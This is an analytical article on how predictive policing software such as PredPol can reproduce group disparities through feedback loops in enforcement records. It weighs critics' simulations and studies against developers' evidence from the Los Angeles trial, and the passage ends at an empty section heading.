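# Feedback loops in data-driven enforcement: how skewed reporting and surveillance data reproduce group disparities

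## How enforcement records are made and fed back

Police forces decide where to patrol, and sometimes which people to watch, partly based on records of past offences. Since about 2010, some have used software that estimates from these records where the next offences will occur or who will commit them. Officers act on these estimates and write new records, which the software uses for its next estimates. This cycle, in which a model's output changes the data it is later trained on, is called a feedback loop.

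If the police watch one neighbourhood or ethnic group more closely than another, they will record more of its offences. A model trained on those records may count the extra records as extra crime and direct the police back to the same people. Whether this happens, and how badly, depends on the kind of offence, who brings it to police attention, and how the police use forecasts to assign patrols.

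### From an offence to a record

A recorded offence is one that appears in an agency's data. Many offences are never recorded, and those that are enter the data in one of two ways. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) call an incident "discovered" if police observed it directly where the forecast had sent them, and "reported" if a resident told the police, for example by calling 911.

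Burglary mostly enters police records by the second route. The main factor is whether the householder decides to call the police. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) uses a US government survey that asks people about crimes, including those the police never heard of. It estimates that the police heard of 40.7% of burglaries, 75% of motor vehicle thefts and about 25% of other household thefts. Victims may not report a crime because they think it too trivial, doubt that the police would or could help, or fear reprisal.

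An arrest comes later in the process than a crime report. According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), US police cleared 17.4% of reported property crimes in 2025, mostly by arresting someone. If burglary followed that average, 100 burglaries would lead to about 41 crime reports and seven cleared cases. Whether a model uses crime reports or arrests therefore matters a good deal, because arrest data are a much smaller sample and depend more on police choices.

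Drug possession, by contrast, has no victim to call the police, so the main crime survey in England and Wales leaves it out of its count, as the Office for National Statistics (ONS) explains in its bulletin for the year to June 2026. Possession usually enters the data because an officer stopped and searched somebody. The first coronavirus lockdown, in spring 2020, came close to a natural experiment. Recorded drug offences in England and Wales rose 22% on the previous year in April and 44% in May, to 20,687, according to Police Professional's *Proactive policing sees drug-related crimes rise during coronavirus lockdown* (2020). Most of the rise was in possession, and the ONS attributed it to proactive police work. Theft and robbery fell steeply over the same months, as Police Professional's *Drug offences rise during lockdown while most other crimes drop* reported. Drug use may also have changed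 during lockdown, but a 44% rise in a year is hard to explain without the extra searches.

The UK government counted 269,321 drug seizures in England and Wales in the year to March 2025, up 24%, but warned that enforcement activity can heavily affect the number. It refers readers to survey estimates for drug use itself. The Office for National Statistics says police records in general are "better indicators of police activity than crime trends" because recording practices keep changing.

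Most categories of crime enter the records by both routes. A neighbour may phone about a drug dealer, and a patrol may catch a burglar in the act. Reported incidents are not a neutral measure of crime either, because the share of offences that victims report can vary between areas or groups. This is known as differential reporting, and one cause is how much people trust the police. In *To predict and serve?*, an influential critique of predictive policing, Lum and Isaac (2016) acknowledge that much of the skew in police data may come from residents' reporting rather than from patrols. They add that the balance between the two is unknown and probably differs by type of crime.

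### Forecasting places and forecasting people

*Predictive Policing* (2013), a guide for police departments from the US research institute RAND, defines its subject as the use of statistical predictions to identify likely targets for police intervention. It covers methods for forecasting crimes, offenders and victims, and for identifying who committed past crimes. A 2026 overview by the R Street Institute, a US think tank, describes two families of methods that emerged in practice.

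Place-based predictive policing forecasts where offences will occur and directs patrols there. It extends hot spot policing, an older practice that concentrates officers on small areas with high crime counts. The best-known product, PredPol, grew out of a collaboration between the Los Angeles Police Department and the University of California, Los Angeles. It forecast property crime in boxes about 500 feet across and became the most widely used software of its kind in the United States. Another place-based method, risk terrain modelling, estimates risk from features of the environment, such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings, rather than starting from past crimes.

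Person-based predictive policing scores individuals by their estimated risk of offending or of becoming a victim. Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which ran from 2012 to 2019, scored residents from 0 to 500 for their risk of involvement in violence, as shooter or victim. The R Street Institute reports that RAND evaluated the first version and found that people on the list were more likely to be arrested but no less likely to be shot. Where arrests are also used to calculate the score, the feedback loop affects a particular person instead of a neighbourhood. From 2011, the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used an algorithm to flag likely future offenders, some of them minors, and repeatedly sent deputies to their homes. During these visits, deputies could notice offences that would have gone unnoticed at homes they did not visit.

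Many departments use data to choose both neighbourhoods and individuals. The University of Texas at Austin's *How Bias Sneaks into Big-Data Policing*, an article on the work of the sociologist Sarah Brayne, describes patrol forces doing this. Standalone prediction products have since become rarer. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company renamed itself Geolitica. SoundThinking later took over its clients and now sells prediction as part of a larger package. PredPol still dominates the research, largely because its developers published the algorithm.

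### What PredPol's formula contains

The formula comes from seismology, where it describes aftershocks. In a self-exciting model each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted rate nearby, much as an earthquake raises the chance of another. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divided each police district into boxes of 150 by 150 metres and gave box *n* at time *t* the predicted rate

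$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_n^i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_n^i)}$$

Here $\mu_n$ is the steady baseline rate of events in the box. The sum covers every past event in the box, and $t_n^i$ is the time of the *i*-th event. The parameter $\theta$ is the average number of further events that one event triggers, and $\omega$ sets how fast the effect fades. If $\theta$ were 0.3 and $\omega$ were 0.1 per day, for example, a burglary would add 0.03 expected burglaries per day at first and about half that a week later, for a total of 0.3 over all future time.

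Every morning at four o'clock, the software re-estimated the parameters from the previous 365 days of police records, ranked the boxes by $\lambda_n$ and put the top 20 on a map for the patrols. A box with many records over the year got a high baseline, which made the forecasts stable. In one Los Angeles division, 97% of the algorithm's boxes appeared again the next day and 62% were still there after thirty days, compared with 27% and 3% of the boxes chosen by a human analyst. The software therefore kept directing officers to the same blocks, but this repetition doesn't prove feedback, because a box with a real and lasting burglary problem should reappear.

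Every quantity in the formula comes from records. The "events" are entries in a police database, and the formula has no term for the share of offences that residents report or the hours that officers spend in a box. If two boxes each have ten burglaries in a year, but residents report eight in one and four in the other, the first gets roughly twice the baseline. Ensign and colleagues conclude that PredPol in essence predicts where incidents "will be reported or discovered". Lum and Isaac similarly describe predictive policing as "predicting future policing, not future crime".

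That slogan fits drug possession better than car theft, which three in four victims report to the police regardless of patrols. The Los Angeles trials covered only burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Mohler and colleagues, two of whom co-founded PredPol and three others of whom sat on its advisory board, acknowledge that victims underreport all three crimes. They suggest that future models might include patrol times and locations "to close the feedback loop between officers, criminals, and the algorithms".

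### The loop in four steps

1. **Skewed records.** The data over-represent one area, because police spent more time there or because residents reported more of what happened.
2. **Forecast.** The model fits the data and ranks that area higher than its offending warrants.
3. **Deployment.** Commanders send more officers to it.
4. **New records.** The officers discover offences there that they would have missed elsewhere, and those records enter the data for the next forecast.

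RAND's guide *Predictive Policing* describes almost the same cycle but interprets it quite differently. The cycle runs from data collection through analysis and police operations to "criminal response", which the next round of data measures. If burglaries fall after a patrol, the records fall too, and the department concludes that the patrol worked. Critics argue that the new data also measure the patrol itself. Both effects can occur at once, with the drop in crime lowering the count and the police presence raising it.

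Simulations can show the feedback loop operating under stated assumptions. In a model of Baltimore, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found that patrols were spread less evenly among neighbourhoods after about a year than on the first day. However, a simulation's results depend a good deal on the rule it uses for how patrols create records.

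### A worked example: two equal areas

Areas A and B each have 1,000 drug offences a month. The police have 100 patrol shifts a month, and each shift discovers one offence in either area. Nobody reports offences, and patrols don't deter them. For historical reasons, the police start with 60 shifts in A and 40 in B.

At the end of the month the records contain 60 offences in A and 40 in B. A model trained on them estimates that A has one and a half times as much crime as B. If the department divides its shifts in proportion to the forecast, it sends 60 to A and 40 to B, and next month's records again split 60 to 40. If the two areas have the same amount of crime and A receives a share *s* of the patrols, A also accounts for a share *s* of the records. Any starting split, whether 50/50 or 90/10, therefore reproduces itself.

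This is persistence, meaning that an initial skew in the records carries over from round to round but does not grow. It still does harm, because an offender in A has a 6% chance each month of entering the records and an offender in B a 4% chance, indefinitely. If one ethnic group lives mainly in A, the arrest figures will show it offending 50% more than its neighbours. More data will not correct the skew, since each month's records repeat it.

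Now change only the deployment rule. From the second month the department sends every shift to whichever area has more records so far.

| Month | Shifts in A / B | New records in A / B | A's share of all records so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 | 60% |
| 2 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 80% |
| 3 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 87% |
| 4 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 90% |
| 12 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 97% |

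Offending has not changed, yet the records grow more lopsided every month. If the model keeps only a year of data, as PredPol did, B's 40 offences drop out in month 13 and B appears to have no crime.

Amplification is the growth of the skew from round to round. It can stop short of the extreme. For example, if the department always keeps 20 shifts in the lower-ranked area, A's share of the records climbs towards 80% and levels off. In a runaway loop, amplification continues until nearly all enforcement goes to one area or group, however small the true difference between them. In this example, the true difference is zero. Ensign and colleagues used an urn model, in which draws of coloured balls represent patrol decisions, and found that a gap between crime rates of 10% and 11% was enough to produce a runaway loop.

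Real deployments fall between the two rules. PredPol's list of 20 boxes is a winner-take-all ranking, but it governed only part of police time. In the Los Angeles trials of Mohler and colleagues, officers visited the boxes when free from other calls, for an average of 31 minutes per box per day. The example also leaves out residents' reports, which keep coming from B even when no officer is there, and deterrence, a fall in offending caused by the presence or expectation of enforcement.

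### Three views of the loop

Critics argue that enforcement data reinforce themselves, citing a simulation in which Lum and Isaac applied PredPol's algorithm to drug records from Oakland, California. PredPol's founders reply with a study of Los Angeles. According to The Markup (2021), they found that the overall arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether software or human analysts had chosen the hot spots. A third view is that the records mislead even without a loop, because victims in some places report less than victims in others. The disagreement is partly about the mathematics of whether an initial skew grows, settles or fades once reported incidents enter the data. It is also about whether extra policing raises recorded offences by discovering more of them or lowers them by deterring crime, and whether software does worse than the policing it replaces. A further question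 is how far the same loop affects audits, benefit checks and border stops. The answers to these questions bear on whether agencies should correct the data, restrict their use or abandon the forecasts.

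## The case that enforcement data reinforces itself

The critics' argument starts from a doubt about crime statistics that long predates predictive software. In 1963 the sociologists John Kitsuse and Aaron Cicourel urged colleagues to read official figures as records of what the police and courts do. Others had come close to this view decades earlier. Isaac's *Human in the Loop* (2018) describes a 1936 study by Robison that traced New York's juvenile delinquency figures to unequal treatment by the justice system, rather than directly to race or class. In 1941 Beattie added that local politics tempted departments to "report those facts which show a good administrative record".

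Marijuana arrests in New York are the clearest of Isaac's examples. In the early 1990s the police department took up "broken windows" policing, the aggressive pursuit of minor offences. Arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003. The location of the arrests also changed. The transit police made 499 in 1995 and only 57 in 2003, while the housing police went from none in 1994 to 3,769 in 2003, and mainly Black and Latino neighbourhoods came to have the largest share. Public smoking may have grown over the decade, but almost certainly not twentyfold, so a map of these arrests would mostly show where the department had posted its officers.

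### Harcourt's ratchet

Records like these are a poor guide to crime, but they create a feedback loop only when someone uses them to choose the next target. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt analyzes the result, which he calls the ratchet effect, in *Against Prediction* (2007), a book that opposes the use of group statistics in policing and punishment. The ratchet effect is a growing gap between a group's share of offenders and its share of the people arrested, convicted or supervised by the justice system.

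Harcourt grants the police their premise that one group offends at a higher rate. In the book's example, which Diggit Magazine's *The irrationality of ethnic profiling* summarises, a city has a million residents. A minority of 200,000 offends at a rate of 8% and the majority at 6%, so the minority supplies 16,000 of the city's 64,000 offenders, or 25%. The police carry out 10,000 searches, say of cars for drugs. If they search at random, they catch 160 members of the minority and 480 of the majority, so the minority makes up 25% of the people caught, the same as its share of offenders.

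Now the police concentrate on the minority because of its higher rate. In Harcourt's version, they direct 4,000 of the 10,000 searches at the minority. They catch 680 people instead of 640, and the minority's share of them rises from 25% to 47%. If a department gives the minority half of all searches, it will catch 400 minority members and 300 other people, so the minority makes up 57% of those caught. If the department then gives the minority 57% of the next 10,000 searches because of this result, the minority's share of those caught rises to 64%.

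| Round | Minority's share of searches | Minority / majority caught | Minority's share of those caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random searches | 20% | 160 / 480 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% | 400 / 300 | 57% |
| 2 | 57% | 457 / 257 | 64% |
| 3 | 64% | 512 / 216 | 70% |
| 4 | 70% | 563 / 178 | 76% |
| 8 | 88% | 706 / 71 | 91% |

Let $s_t$ be the minority's share of searches in round *t*, and let $a$ and $b$ be the offending rates of the minority and the majority. If each round's searches follow the previous round's catches, then

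$$\frac{s_{t+1}}{1-s_{t+1}} = \frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}$$

With rates of 8% and 6%, the odds grow by a third every round. With equal rates they stay the same, as in areas A and B. The ratchet amplifies a real difference between the groups, even a small one, and can do so without any initial prejudice. At rates of 8% and 6%, a department that begins with random searches and then follows its own catch figures will, after five rounds, aim more than half its searches at a fifth of the population.

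Moving from random searches to an even split raises the number of people caught by only 9%, from 640 to 700. It also raises a minority offender's risk of capture from 1% to 2.5% and lowers a majority offender's from 1% to about 0.6%.

The calculation depends heavily on how the department reads its own figures. In every round the police find an offender in 8% of minority searches and 6% of majority searches, so a department that divided catches by searches would see the true rates from the start. If it cared only about catches, it would then search only the minority from the first day. That would be harsher than the ratchet, but it would involve no feedback. The gradual drift happens only if the police mistake a group's share of the people caught for its share of offending. A competent analyst might well avoid that mistake. PredPol's formula cannot divide by police effort, because it has no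 term for patrol hours. The ratchet is perhaps a better argument against such software than against the highway police Harcourt devised it to describe.

The other assumption is that people offend at the same rate however often the police search them. Economists who defend profiling assume instead that extra searches deter the minority until its offending rate falls to the majority's. *Against Prediction* therefore separates a group's "natural" offending rate, which would hold if the police searched at random, from its "real" rate under the searches they actually make. Deterrence can stop the ratchet, because once the real rates are equal, each group's share of the catches equals its share of the searches. But the skew remains. If the real rates become equal when the minority is receiving 60% of searches, it will continue to make up 60% of the people caught but only 20% of the offenders.

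Harcourt also uses deterrence to argue against profiling. If the police search the majority less, some of its members will offend more, and because the majority is much larger, total crime could rise. For example, if minority offending fell by one percentage point and majority offending rose by half a point, the city would have 2,000 fewer minority offenders and 4,000 more majority ones. Whether this happens depends on how strongly each group responds to policing. The statistician Cosma Shalizi accepts the argument as a proof within its model, but wrote in a 2007 review, *Harcourt contra divinationem*, that nobody had any idea how strong that response is. Harcourt concedes that data on highway searches measure neither the response nor the natural rates of offending. The ratchet argument shows what happens if police act on catch figures, but it doesn't establish how often they do.

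### The Oakland simulation

Showing the mechanism at work in real records requires a measure of crime that doesn't come from the police. *To predict and serve?*, by Lum and Isaac, uses the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, a large US government health survey that asks a representative sample of people whether they use illegal drugs. Because the survey is national, Lum and Isaac combined its 2011 results with a synthetic population of Oakland, an artificial set of residents whose characteristics and addresses match the census. They used the survey's figures on which kinds of people use drugs to estimate how many users lived in each square of a 150-metre grid.

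They compared this map with the Oakland police department's drug records for 2010. The records cluster in West Oakland and along International Boulevard, two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents. Drug arrests were about 200 times as common there as elsewhere in the city. The estimated drug users are spread much more evenly. Their numbers vary mainly with population density, although Isaac notes that they are also higher along International Boulevard.

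The survey has its own errors, since some people conceal drug use from interviewers and national patterns may not fit one city. Lum and Isaac answer that people have far more reason to hide drugs from the police than from a health survey. That is a good reason to trust the survey more than the arrest data, but its estimates could still be wrong for a particular street.

Lum and Isaac next ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. According to the slides accompanying *To predict and serve?*, each forecast used the previous six months of records, half the period PredPol used in Los Angeles. The algorithm flagged the squares with the highest predicted rates, and they counted how often it flagged each one. If police had followed the forecasts, Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of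 other races at one and a half times the white rate. Drug use was roughly equal across these groups, according to the survey. Low-income households would also have received a disproportionate share of the patrols.

This run included no feedback, because the simulated patrols added nothing to the data. Each day's forecast used the Oakland police's actual records. The study's twofold racial gap comes from the skew already in those records, which the algorithm passed on to the patrols.

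Lum and Isaac then changed one assumption so that officers would find more crime the longer they spent in a place, as they might if they were under pressure to make arrests. In every square that the algorithm targeted, they raised the number of recorded crimes by 20% and fed the extra records into later forecasts. The ratio of the predicted crime rate in targeted squares to the rate in the rest of the city rose above its level in the run on unaltered data, so the forecasts increasingly concentrated crime in the squares that the police were already visiting.

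The 20% increase is an assumption that makes the direction of the result unsurprising, but it also limits the size of the effect. Patrolling a square with no recorded drug crime adds no records, because 20% of zero is zero, and a square that the algorithm picks every day ends up with at most 1.2 times its original records. Ensign and colleagues proved the following year that a feedback loop can run away.

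The simulation does show, more narrowly, that a forecasting method that uses no data on race still sends patrols to Black neighbourhoods when its records over-represent them. PredPol's founders had advertised the lack of racial data as a protection against profiling, but it would not have protected anyone in Oakland, because location carried the same information.

### The exchange over Oakland

PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, objected in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that the company leaves drug crime out of its forecasts because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. He said it works with offences such as robbery, assault and car theft. Oakland was not a PredPol customer, though its mayor had repeatedly sought more than $150,000 to buy the software. The Markup also points out that the study involved no actual PredPol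 predictions.

Lum answered in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit where Lum was lead statistician. Drugs were a practical choice because an independent survey of drug use could serve as a baseline. Lum wrote that the argument applies to any offence and any model that treats police records as accurate. Drug forecasting was not hypothetical either, because the US National Institute of Justice was then running a contest that required it. Isaac later cited emails from 2012 and 2013 between PredPol and the San Francisco police, in which the company's lobbyist listed drug crime among the offences that "we predict".

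The emails undermine the company's account of itself, but they are a sales pitch and don't show that any department received drug forecasts. The reply is weaker where it claims that the result generalizes. Burglary and car theft records depend much less on patrols, and Lum and Isaac never ran a comparable test on them, so their result doesn't extend to the product as PredPol describes it. But MacDonald accepts the critics' premise that selective enforcement makes drug records unfit for forecasting. If so, a department that forecasts from them should expect the simulated result.

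A second objection is that Lum and Isaac's baseline placed drug users at their homes, although people also carry and use drugs elsewhere. HRDAG replies that most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or at parties and nightclubs, and that about 65% of the Oakland incidents involved possession rather than sale. This answers only part of the objection, because a party or nightclub is not the user's home, and the remaining incidents, about a third, largely concern dealing, which Lum accepts is less likely to happen near where a person lives. The reply also creates a further problem. If most use happens indoors, a patrol can find only the part that happens in the street, and the neighbourhoods with the most street dealing need not be those with the most users. Some of the 200-fold gap may therefore reflect where drugs are visible, but it isn't possible to tell from the study how much.

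Lum's further reply is better. The run with extra discoveries doesn't use the baseline. Even if the police began with perfectly representative records, the records would become unrepresentative as patrols found extra crime wherever the algorithm sent them. This is correct, provided that patrols do find extra crime.

Critics of the study also said that PredPol trains on crime reports, not arrests. Lum pointed out that the Oakland data used in the simulation were also crime reports, and included incidents that led to no arrest or citation. The article had caused the confusion by calling the records "drug arrests", a simplification that Lum attributed to a strict word limit.

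But Lum went on to argue that anyone who expects a different result from crime reports must believe that the police know about crime equally in all places and then arrest people only in poor and minority ones. The objection doesn't require anything so implausible. It requires only that crime reports depend less on patrols than arrests do, because that dependence drives the feedback loop. Reports can meet this condition and still be skewed, so Lum's answer shows that they may mislead a model, but not that they set off a loop. Isaac cites a finding by the economist Steven Levitt that a 10% increase in police officers per head went with a 1.54% rise in the rate at which people reported household larceny, which means that reported incidents respond only slightly to policing.

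### Records from departments under investigation

Lum and Isaac used real records but studied a hypothetical deployment. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) looked for real deployments in places where the records were most suspect. "Dirty data" ordinarily means missing or wrong entries in a database. They extended the term to data shaped by corrupt, biased or unlawful policing, including false reports, manipulated statistics and records of arrests based on planted evidence.

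This can distort different records in opposite directions, as it did in New York. More than a hundred retired police commanders said in a survey that pressure to cut crime had led some supervisors to manipulate the statistics. Some precinct commanders went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints. Officers also had quotas for arrests and summonses, and a former narcotics detective testified that his squad had met them by fabricating drug charges. The records therefore understated serious crime and overstated street offending.

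Richardson and colleagues selected 13 US jurisdictions that had developed or used predictive policing at around the same time that a government investigation, a court or a legal settlement had documented corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices by their police. They then compared the dates of the misconduct and the predictive policing, and searched public documents for signs that data from the period of misconduct had reached the predictive system. This method can identify places where this problem is most likely, but not how common it is, because they chose every case for its misconduct and had no comparison group of better-behaved departments.

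In nine of the 13, they concluded that such data had been available to train or inform a predictive system, which is a weaker claim than saying it was used. The strength of the link varies a great deal among the nine. In the other four, the evidence was inconclusive.

The link between unlawful policing and the data behind risk scores is strongest in Chicago. The Justice Department examined police records there from 2011 to 2016 and found unconstitutional force that fell disproportionately on Black and Latino residents. It also found officers' reports that video contradicted, some of which had led to false arrests and convictions. An earlier American Civil Liberties Union study concluded that many of the police department's street stops were unlawful. During the same years, the police department ran its Strategic Subject List. The city published the variables behind the list's risk score,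 and most came from arrests, including arrests for drugs, weapons and violence.

According to *To predict and serve?*, the list had about 400 people on it in late 2013, when a police commander visited one of them, 22-year-old Robert McDaniel, to warn him against committing crimes. McDaniel had no violent record. By 2017 the published data covered 398,684 people, including 56% of all Black men under 30 in the city. More than a third of the people listed had never been arrested or been the victim of a crime, and almost 70% of that group had a high risk score.

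Chicago also comes closest to an observed loop. In the year after the police began using the list, people on it were 50% more likely than similar people off it to have a contact card, the form officers fill in after a street stop. Contact cards were not among the published variables for the score, so a stop alone would not raise it. An arrest could, and RAND found that people on the list were also arrested more often. Richardson and colleagues do not show the last step of the loop, because they do not follow anyone's score from one version of the list to the next or estimate how different the scores would be without the unlawful arrests.

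New Orleans very likely also used records tainted by unlawful and biased policing, though the evidence is less direct. The Justice Department's 2011 report described unlawful stops, searches and arrests by the city's police, and racial disparities in youth arrests too large to be plausibly explained by differences in offending. In 2012 the city accepted free software from the data-analysis company Palantir, which it used until 2018 to forecast crime and identify people at risk of violence. City officials' slides list police reports, field information cards and calls for service among the inputs, and "Dirty Data, Bad Predictions" found no sign that anyone had cleaned this data.

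It is less certain whether those records distorted the output. According to the city, the people the system identified were overwhelmingly young, African American and male, the same people the police had targeted. As the paper concedes, there could be other explanations, and a system that correctly identified those at risk of being shot might have produced a similar list.

The New Orleans investigation also found a feedback loop that did not involve software. Officers had improperly targeted transgender residents for arrest, sometimes under an old law against "crimes against nature". People convicted under this law were placed on the sex offender registry. They came to make up about 40% of it, and 80% of them were Black. Because the department had to monitor everyone on the registry, each arrest that led to a conviction under the law also led to more surveillance of the same person.

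A federal court found in 2013 that the sheriff's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, had made unconstitutional, racially biased traffic stops of Latino drivers, but there is no evidence that the office ever used predictive software. Four cities in the county did use or test it, and at least two of them had access to a regional platform that held the sheriff's data. That data may have gone into their forecasts, but nobody has established that it did. Richardson and colleagues introduce Maricopa as one of their nine jurisdictions, but in their appendix they mark the evidence there "Unclear", as they do for Baltimore, Ferguson and Milwaukee.

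Some of the remaining cases are also weak. The evidence that Suffolk County, New York, had a predictive system consists of media reports, and the vendor is unknown. In Miami, the Justice Department had found that officers used their guns excessively, which is grave misconduct but gives little reason to think that the city's burglary records are wrong. The study makes a convincing case that departments adopted these systems without asking whether their data were fit for the purpose, but it doesn't measure how the data affected any forecast.

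Whatever the size of that effect, none of the legal settlements the paper reviewed restricted the use of data from the years of misconduct. A department could therefore reform its stops and searches but keep training models on records of the old ones.

Vendors tried to address some of this by leaving out the records that depend most on police discretion. PredPol excluded drug offences and traffic citations. HunchLab, a rival place-based product, used residents' calls as its data on minor disorder offences, on the grounds that calls are free of enforcement bias. Richardson and colleagues reply that call data also depends on police discretion, because officers still decide whether a call describes a crime and which one. Los Angeles police misrecorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012, though there is no evidence that these entries reached PredPol.

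The paper also suggests that calls from the public can feed the loop. When people see the police constantly in one neighbourhood, they may come to regard its residents as dangerous and report them for harmless behaviour. If so, patrols would increase the incidents the public reports as well as those the police discover, and leaving arrests out of the data would not break the loop. The paper cites research on racial stereotypes and a New York study of complaints to the city's non-emergency line. The study found that in poorer, mostly non-white areas that had gained many white residents, complaints about minor disorder rose faster, and summonses and arrests were three times as likely to follow. This links the complaints to who moved in, but the paper cites no comparison of calls before and after a change in patrols, which would be needed to link them to police presence.

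## The developers' case that the loop is weak in practice

PredPol's designers accept that a model trained on biased arrests can reinforce that bias, and Mohler, Raje and colleagues (2018) cite the Oakland simulation when acknowledging this in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*. But the company says its own product works differently, because it learns from crimes that victims report and sends officers to prevent offences rather than to make arrests.

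### Data from victims

PredPol's model used only the type, place and time of past offences, according to a company text that Santa Cruz Tech Beat (2019) reprinted. The company advised departments to leave out drug offences and argued that the remaining data came from victims. Its chief executive, MacDonald, told The Markup for *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) that victims of burglary or car theft are likely to file a police report.

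This matters because such records depend little on patrols. Suppose that areas A and B each have 100 burglaries a month, that residents report 41 in each, and that officers come across one more for every 20 patrol shifts. If the police start with 60 shifts in A and 40 in B, the records will show 44 burglaries in A and 43 in B. A department that divides the next month's shifts in proportion will split them almost evenly, so the initial skew nearly disappears in one round. With drug offences, the same department would have kept its 60/40 split indefinitely. The choice of data helps less if the department sends every shift to the top-ranked area, because A would still rank first by one burglary.

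Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, allow that a loop might still form around reported crime, but they point out that it would draw police towards places where residents are calling for help. That outcome is much less troubling than a loop around arrests.

Some researchers outside PredPol found the argument about data persuasive. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who began studying the subject out of concern for racial justice, wrote in The Appeal's *The Truth About Predictive Policing and Race* (2018) that the company avoided drug crimes and arrest data because it knew the results would be discriminatory. The criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe's team in Philadelphia similarly kept arrests and other police-generated data out of its forecasts, according to the National Academies' workshop proceedings, *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025).

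However, PredPol did not enforce its advice. The Markup obtained 5.9 million of the company's predictions for 38 US agencies from 2018 to 2021, and found that four of the agencies had used the software to forecast drug crimes. In one, Piscataway, New Jersey, the software made nearly 9,600 drug predictions, as well as many for drunk driving and traffic. The town's police chief could not recall any instruction to avoid particular crimes. MacDonald said that agencies made their own decisions after the company set them up.

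The objection about drug crimes applies to only four of the 38 agencies. A more general problem is that "reported by victims" described the kinds of crime PredPol preferred, not the individual records. Experts and police told The Markup that the automatic feeds included incidents reported by officers as well as by the public. In Plainfield, New Jersey, the crime reports did not distinguish between the two. In Elgin, Illinois, the deputy police chief said that the algorithm had received data on 911 calls and on the incidents behind arrests at a low-income housing complex. Some of those arrests were for trespassing by people whom the complex had banned. The software went on to make 2,900 predictions there in 29 months. The loop for burglary and car theft is probably weak, but not necessarily absent.

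### Deterrence and the protection of victims

PredPol describes its ultimate goal as deterrence, with "no crime, no victim, and nobody to arrest". Mohler and colleagues think that someone who lives or works near a box, and might have committed a burglary, sees an officer there and decides to lie low. If the same person sees another officer a few hours later, the effect may last well beyond either visit. On this account, the feedback corrects a high forecast instead of confirming it, because patrols reduce the number of new records in a box, its predicted rate falls, and the software eventually sends officers elsewhere.

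The designers also argue that critics look only at suspects and forget victims. In a test on 2013 records from Indianapolis, Mohler, Raje and colleagues forecast aggravated assault, robbery, burglary and car theft, all of which have victims who can call the police. Black residents would still have received 1.5 to 2.5 times as much patrol per head as white residents, and Hispanic residents two to four times as much. Evening out the patrols would remove an injustice if biased arrests had produced this pattern, but it would take protection away from these residents if they really were victims more often. The researchers say they cannot tell from the data alone which is true. MacDonald assumed that these residents were victims more often when he explained why the company had not adopted the researchers' more even version of the algorithm.

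Both arguments depend on patrols preventing crime. Oakland had approved the purchase of PredPol, but its police department cancelled the contract after an internal committee found no credible evidence that the software reduced crime, as Lum and Isaac recount in The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*.

### The Los Angeles trial

The company's main evidence was the randomised trial that Mohler and colleagues ran with the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. It covered the Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest divisions. Each day the algorithm and a police crime analyst separately produced maps with 20 boxes. The analysts spent up to two hours a day on theirs and mostly placed boxes near recent crimes. Officers received one of the two sets, chosen at random after both were ready. The maps looked identical, and neither officers nor commanders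 knew which kind they had. Officers chose their own tactics inside the boxes. The researchers dropped days when the analyst was absent, which left 249 algorithm days and 261 analyst days.

They estimated that patrols at the average level cut burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles by 7.4% on algorithm days, or 4.3 crimes per division per week. The estimate for analyst days was 3.5%. These figures come from a regression:

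$$Y_{ij} = \mu_j + \beta_k X_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is the number of target crimes in division *j* on day *i*, $\mu_j$ is the division's expected daily crime with no patrols in the boxes, and $X_{ij}$ is the minutes officers spent in the boxes. The slope $\beta_k$ is the change in crime per extra minute under map type *k*, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random error. The slope was −0.00098 with the algorithm's maps, or about one fewer crime per 1,000 minutes, and −0.00047 with the analysts' maps.

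Only the algorithm's slope differed significantly from zero, but this does not show that the algorithm did better, because the gap between the slopes is smaller than its own standard error (the slopes' standard errors were 0.00043 and 0.00051). Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm cut crime by more, although they open the same paper by saying that the algorithm doubled the crime prevented.

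Neither slope is clear evidence of deterrence, because the random draw determined which map officers carried but not how long they spent in the boxes, which depended on how busy they were. Officers have less free time on days with a lot of crime, so crime and time in the boxes could move in opposite directions even if the patrols deterred nobody. Comparing algorithm days directly with analyst days avoids this problem and shows little difference. In Foothill, the police recorded 346 target crimes on 62 algorithm days and 347 on 62 analyst days. This does not rule out deterrence, since both maps may have prevented some crime.

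A comparison within Southwest bears more directly on the feedback loop. Because the algorithm made a map every day, Mohler and colleagues could count the crimes in its boxes even on days when officers carried the analyst's map instead. On those days, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% of the division's target crimes. When officers had the algorithm's map, the share was 3.9%. If patrols had been adding many records of burglary and car theft, the share should have gone up. The difference is only 46 crimes against 38, which could easily be chance, so this is weak evidence of deterrence. But it gives no sign that patrols were discovering many of these crimes, which is consistent with the developers' argument about data.

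### Arrests during the trial

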